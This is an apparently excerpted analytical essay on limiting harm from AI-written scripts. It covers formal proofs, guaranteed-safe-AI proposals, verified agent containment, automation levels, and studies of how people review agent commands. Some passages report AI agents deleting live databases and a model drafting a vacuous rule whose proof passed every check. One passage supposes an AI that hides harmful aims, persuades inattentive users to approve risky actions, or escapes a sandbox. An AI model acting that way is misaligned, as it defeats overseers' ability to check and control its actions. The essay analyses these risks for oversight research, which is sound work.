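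Suppose the script takes the names from a list that visitors to her website filled in. One visitor could enter `../letters.txt`, and the script would overwrite `/home/ana/letters.txt`. The statement is then false, so no proof exists and the checker rejects the script. The AI could repair the script by adding a line that skips any name containing a slash or equal to `..`, and then prove the statement for the new version.

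The second fact does not account for links. If `/home/ana/small/cat.jpg` is a link to a file elsewhere, writing to it changes the other file. The proof is then valid but rests on a false assumption, as with the clean-up script that followed 614 links out of the folder it was deleting. Ana's computer would have to make sure that the folder contains no links before it starts the script.

For a rule this simple, a sandbox is the better choice because it needs no proof and can apply the same limit to any script. Proofs are more useful for rules about results, such as that each small copy must show the right photograph, or that a script merging two address books must keep every address. A sandbox can't check whether a script follows such rules, but in principle a proof can establish this before the script touches a file.

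### Proofs for powerful AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend proof-carrying code to the most powerful AI. People would write the rules, with help from AI. The AI could write both the program and its proof, but not the checker. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would build only sequences that came with a proof of safety.

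Their argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one may take great intelligence, but a program of 300 lines can check it. An AI may well be able to persuade a human reviewer of something false, but it can't prove it, however clever it is. The checker has no beliefs to manipulate, so this is a strong answer to the old worry about an oracle that manipulates its readers.

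They are less convincing about how easy the rules would be to write. One of their examples is a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to state formally. But the agent at PocketOS used a valid token when it deleted the live database, so a system that provably obeyed this rule would have let it in.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the rule in a more realistic setting by adding a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification, provided the world model is right. In Ana's case, the world model would include the facts about file names and links.

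An imperfect world model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability over a thousand steps falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Programs that AI has proved correct

For decades, the main obstacle to verifying programs was the labour of writing proofs. People have verified a few large systems, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, which Tegmark and Omohundro say took "gargantuan effort". AI now does much of the proof-writing.

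*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) presents a system that helps a language model write proof hints for Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether a program meets its written specification. With the system, Claude Sonnet 3.5, already an old model, added the hints the verifier needed for 86% of the programs in a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points more than without it. The system also checks that the model has not changed the program, since the model could otherwise make its task easier by proving something about a different program.

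*AlgoVeri* (2026) sets the harder task of writing an implementation, a specification and a proof. According to *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of *AlgoVeri*'s 77 tasks in Dafny but only 7.8% in Lean, where the AI has to construct more of the proof itself. *Goedel-Code-Prover*'s system solved 62.3% in Lean, though the comparison does not control for computing power. According to *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code had written specifications, programs and proofs for more than thirty published algorithms by November 2026, including the Hopcroft-Tarjan algorithm for triconnectivity, which tests whether a network stays connected after the loss of any two points.

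These results make it plausible that an AI could soon attach a proof to an ordinary script with little extra work. But textbook algorithms are unusually well suited to proof because people agree on what a correct answer is. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests proofs inside large software projects, where they depend on many project-specific definitions. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that AI's strong results on mathematical proofs in Lean may not carry over to programs.

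### Verifying the layer around the AI

Developers can prove properties of the software that carries out an AI's requests, rather than of each program. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, May 2026) proposes this approach. Its proof makes no assumptions about the AI's intentions or ability. It shows that whichever actions the AI requests from a fixed list, and in whatever order, the surrounding software will carry out only the permitted ones.

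They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four types of action. The software may read files only inside a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny confirmed each part of the proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The developers do not have to repeat the work when they switch to a more capable model.

The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the verified software. A fault in the operating system could let a program bypass that software, so Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox. They advise against relying on a sandbox alone, citing a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

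Moon and Varshney concede that if an agent is permitted to run any shell command, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on the shell. The verified software would still pass on `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory. Their method therefore suits an agent that chooses from a short list of actions, like the oracle that picks one of sixteen approved commands. It suits a coding agent less well, because such an agent is useful largely for writing and running code that nobody listed in advance.

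### Who writes the rule

A proof guarantees only what is in the rule. Ana's script could fill every small copy with black pixels and still write only inside the right folder. It could also read her letters, since the rule covers only writing. A proof could not have enforced the security rules behind many of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found, because those rules were never stated.

An AI can also write the rule, but the rule may be too weak. Moon and Varshney had Claude models draft the rules and proofs for two agents. They kept the model that drafted each rule from seeing the software, so that it could not just describe what the software already did. In comparison runs, they let it see the software. In one of these runs, the standard form for rules did not fit the agent, and the model left one field empty. The rule about that field then applied to nothing, so it was true whatever the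 agent did. The proof passed every automatic test, including one meant to catch empty rules.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on AI-written verified code, is named for the same kind of failure. Dafny also lets a programmer declare a statement true without proving it, so a user who sees only that verification succeeded still needs to know whether the AI did this.

Many harms are also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but an AI that optimises for it may satisfy it and still cause the harm. For example, a rule that a clean-up script must not delete any file opened in the past year would still let it delete wedding photographs that nobody had opened in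 that time. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by finding cases in which two proposed rules differ.

A rule can still be much easier to read than a program, because one line may limit what a 300-line script can do. People who can't read code probably can't read formal logic either, but experts could write common rules once and present them as plain choices, such as "This program may change files only in the Photos folder". That would work for limits that many users share, but not for rules particular to one owner, such as who may see a shop's orders.

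## What the person contributes between output and effect

Sandboxes and proofs work without anyone reading the code, but most of the earlier cases relied on a person at some point. Some of those people understood exactly what they were starting, while others only triggered it. Researchers have graded human involvement in automated work since the 1970s, but they have mostly not distinguished between understanding an action and only triggering it.

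### Scales that record who decides

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of automation in a study of how people control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. In the version that later researchers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 9 it reports only when its program calls for a report, while at level 10 it acts without involving the person.

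On this scale, a chatbot that suggests `rm -r ~/.cache` is at level 4, and an agent that asks before running the command is at level 5.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The model is meant to help designers decide how far to automate each stage. Someone who runs a clean-up command from a chatbot leaves the analysis and most of the choice to the AI and carries out the action themselves, which is the stage that takes the least knowledge.

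*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver only supplies what the agent lacks, such as a password, and signs off on important actions. An observer can only watch or press an emergency stop. The paper separates these roles from what the agent's tools allow it to do, so an agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised and still be able to do very little.

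All three scales measure who decides or acts, but not whether that person understands the decision. An administrator who knows what `rm -rf ~` does and a beginner who thinks it removes old files are both approvers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's roles to help sort agents by risk, and on that measure their agents would get the same level.

Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They also say that an agent that can do something risky after a simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. That is true if the user approves everything, but it overstates the risk if the user would have refused the action.

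### A scale for executable answers

The scale below grades how much a person has to take in before an AI's answer takes effect.

1. The person acts on prose. Someone who follows written advice on clearing a cache has to find the folder and delete it by hand.
2. The person adapts the code, and so has to know where it belongs and what to change.
3. The person reads the code and then runs it.
4. The person runs the code unread and watches what happens.
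5. The person approves a prompt, usually in the middle of other work.
6. The person approves everything in advance, which means judging the agent instead of its commands.
7. The person is absent, like the customers of a shop whose website runs generated code.

Someone who understands none of the code will usually get stuck at steps 1 and 2. From step 3 onwards, the code runs equally well whether or not the person understands it.

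A user at step 5 who studies each prompt contributes more than a user at step 4 who runs a long script without reading it, so the steps are not ranked by danger.

A user can also approve a command and run unread code in a single action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of an approval prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it also permits whatever code `setup.py` contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

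### The cases side by side

The numbers in the second column refer to the scale above.

| Case | Step | What the person understood | Permissions | Could the effects be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrence trading signals | 1 in form, close to 5 in practice | That a call to the broker commits money, but not why to trade | The customer's trading money | No |
| Empty certificate check from Stack Overflow | 2 | Where the code goes, but often not the risk | The app's network access and its users' passwords | The app can be fixed, but stolen passwords stay stolen |
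| One-line installer | 4 | Who publishes the software | The user's own | Depends on the script |
| Unread script that draws a chart | 4 | What the chart should look like | Usually the user's own | Yes, if it only reads the data |
| Command in a shared ChatGPT conversation | 4 | The explanation, which was false | The user's own, then an administrator's | Passwords can be changed, but money sent is probably gone |
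| Vibe-coded web application | 4 for the owner, 7 for customers | How the pages look and behave | The application's database | The flaw can be fixed, but leaked data can't be recalled |
| Invented package name | 3 to 7 | Perhaps all of the answer, but not the package | The user's own | Stolen tokens can be cancelled, but not what a thief did with them |
| Successful disk cleanup | 5 | The plan | The user's own, minus files that Apple protects | Mostly |
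| Deleted course database | 5 or 6 | Terraform, but not which state file was in use | The live system and its automatic backups | Only with help from AWS |
| Test that deleted a home directory | No known approval | An earlier script | The user's own | Partly |
| Clean-up script and 614 links | Unknown | The aim, but not where the links led | The whole live project | Not from the project's own history |
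| PocketOS database | Unknown | Probably nothing about the deletion | The whole hosting account | Yes, from the host's disaster backups |

Step 4 includes both a harmless chart and a password stealer, so the step alone does not determine the danger. Expertise doesn't determine it either, since the owner of the deleted course database teaches Terraform. In most of the accidental deletions, narrower permissions or a protected copy would have prevented or reversed the loss, even if nobody had understood more.

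The table can't show how often each step leads to harm, since most of its incidents became known only because something went wrong.

### What reading is worth

How much harm people prevent by reading scripts before running them depends on how many they read and how many of the harmful ones they catch. Suppose 10% of scripts are harmful, people read 20% of all scripts, and they catch half of the harmful ones they read. Of 1,000 scripts, 100 are harmful. People read 20 of those, catch 10 and run the other 90, so 9% of all scripts still do harm. If people read every script, they would catch 50 harmful ones, and 5% of all scripts would still do harm.

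In general, the share of scripts that do harm is

h × (1 − r × d)

where h is the share of scripts that are harmful, r the share that people read, and d the share of harmful scripts that readers catch. Better detection helps little while people read so few scripts. If readers catch 90% instead of half but still read only 20%, harm falls from 9% to 8.2%. If they read everything and catch 90%, it falls to 1%.

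Recent experiments suggest realistic values for d. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but had a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they blocked those seven 60% of the time.

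The next table puts these results and Anthropic's test of permission prompts into the formula. It assumes that 10% of scripts are harmful and that someone or something checks every script.

| Who or what checks | Harmful items caught | Scripts that still do harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Python beginners, hidden defects | 17% | 8.3% |
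| All 36 programmers, hidden defects | 39% | 6.1% |
| Advanced programmers, hidden defects | 57% | 4.3% |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 60% | 4.0% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 1.1% |

The tasks were too different for this comparison to be a ranking. Yan's participants may have done well because they read plain descriptions such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that when a prompt shows the raw command, technical users can judge it but others typically can't. The unrequested actions in Yan's study were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and people may have welcomed some of them. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

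Permissions add another factor to the formula. If a sandbox stops 80% of the harmful scripts that people run, harm in the original example falls from 9% to 1.8%. People would have to read every script and catch 82% of the harmful ones to get the same result by reading alone. Tight permissions also make the remaining accidents less severe. The formula doesn't show this because it counts a lost folder and a lost disk the same.

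Suppose a million people with the original reading habits each ask for a script. If every script is different, about 90,000 people will run a harmful one. If they all get the same script, there is a 90% chance that nobody is harmed and a 10% chance that about 900,000 people are. The average number of people harmed is the same, but a company or a government may find one huge accident much harder to deal with than many small ones spread over time.

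A shared script also has more readers. If each user has a 10% chance of reading the harmful script and catching the problem, the chance that the first 50 users all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That helps the other users only if whoever notices can warn them, as on Stack Overflow. The calculation also assumes that readers notice the problem independently of one another. If nobody can see the flaw in the code, having more readers doesn't help.

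### Why approval weakens as systems improve

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern by varying how common the targets were that people had to identify. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets, which is close to the made-up figures above. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced the misses, but not in that condition, where most individuals were already wrong.

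A better AI can make its users worse at checking its code and still be safer overall. Suppose people read every script before running it, the share of harmful scripts falls from 10% to 1%, and the share of those that readers catch falls from 50% to 15%. The share of all scripts that cause harm then falls from 5% to 0.85%, but readers prevent only 15 harmful runs per 10,000 scripts, down from 500.

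Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in factories and aircraft. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She added that operators will not monitor a system properly if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Unlike a silent control panel, a permission prompt requires a response, but requiring a response doesn't guarantee attention. When Bainbridge considered making operators keep a log, she warned that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and pressing a key to approve a command takes even less attention.

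Bainbridge's deeper objection was that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. She called this "an impossible task". Someone who asks an AI for a script they could not have written is in much the same position. She also thought that if the operator only passes on the computer's instructions, the computer might as well use a more reliable device. The judge in the Recurrence case likewise described the customers as a conduit.

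Automation bias is excessive trust in automated output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

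Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs that caution fades within a single session. When a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence of how quickly caution fades.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that being busy is different from checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants did more than run the required checks. In 35 tasks, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

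Participants could not tell from their own confidence that they had missed a defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Feedback seems to have helped more. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of this. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted.

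*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others used paid online workers with little stake in the answer. This is a reason to expect professionals to do better on their own projects than Anthropic's testers did.

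Checking less may also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and missing an error wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). If a missed error wastes 1,000 hours, as the loss of a database might, checking saves time if more than 0.045% of drafts contain one.

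These thresholds assume that a full check finds every error. If it finds only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the 4.5% threshold rises to about 33%. For a user who can't understand the code at all, checking is never worthwhile. Such a user may click through prompts because reading them achieves nothing, and a reminder to be careful would not make reading them more useful.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that how closely software practitioners read a permission request depends on what it asks for. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request "defeats the point of being faster". But 77% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or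 gain extra privileges.

### Mistakes, attacks and an AI's own aims

An honest mistake, such as a stray `~/` in a script, does not depend on who will read the code, so more skilled readers will catch more of these mistakes.

An attacker can choose a command that readers are unlikely to question. The criminals behind the shared ChatGPT conversation surrounded theirs with reassurances about personal files. If attackers can make every harmful script look harmless, d falls to zero, and in the example 10% of scripts do harm no matter how many people read them.

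An AI with harmful aims of its own would have the same reason to hide them, and might learn from the conversation what the user can understand. Feng and colleagues ask how such an agent might gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. None of the accidents above suggests that an AI was trying to do harm. Catch rates measured on mistakes and planted commands therefore probably overstate how often people would catch the kind of AI that the oracle proposals were meant to contain. A sandbox does not depend on anyone spotting a deception, although a capable AI might look for ways to escape it.

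The cases also differ in who bears the loss. Someone who runs a script on their own disk has a strong reason to check it, while the owner of a vibe-coded shop has a weaker one, because a data leak harms customers, who had no chance to refuse the risk.

Expertise helps with flaws that are visible in the code. Among Dissanayake's participants, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. But a command's effect can also depend on something outside the code, such as which state file is in use or where a link points. A layperson may know some of these things better than any programmer. For example, an expert can see that a script deletes a folder called `old` without knowing, as its owner does, that it contains wedding photographs.

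### Whether choosing to run code is enough

One view is that code remains an answer as long as a person chooses whether to run it. The person can then refuse, which doesn't always require being able to read code. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 62% would never give it sensitive data. These rules are crude, but they stop some harmful actions. Yan's participants showed that people without a software background can also refuse sensibly when told in plain words what will happen.

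The opposing view is that a choice without understanding adds little, and this view fits the case of a bare command better. Yudkowsky asks what approval gains, and it gains close to nothing when the person approving can't tell `rm -r ~/.cache` from `rm -rf ~`.

Having more say doesn't necessarily help either. In another of Yan's groups, 35 people wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about the unrequested actions, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. The two figures are not fully comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for an action were not asked about it. But the group with its own rules also blocked fewer of the seven actions overall. Participants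 in every group reported a high degree of control, so these reports are poor evidence of how much control they had.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user is not enough for meaningful responsibility. That seems right when the user sees only a command they can't read. But the user can still decide where the command comes from, what it can reach and what happens if it goes wrong. Before running a clean-up script, for example, they can copy their photographs to an external drive and unplug it, so the copies survive even if the script deletes everything on the computer.
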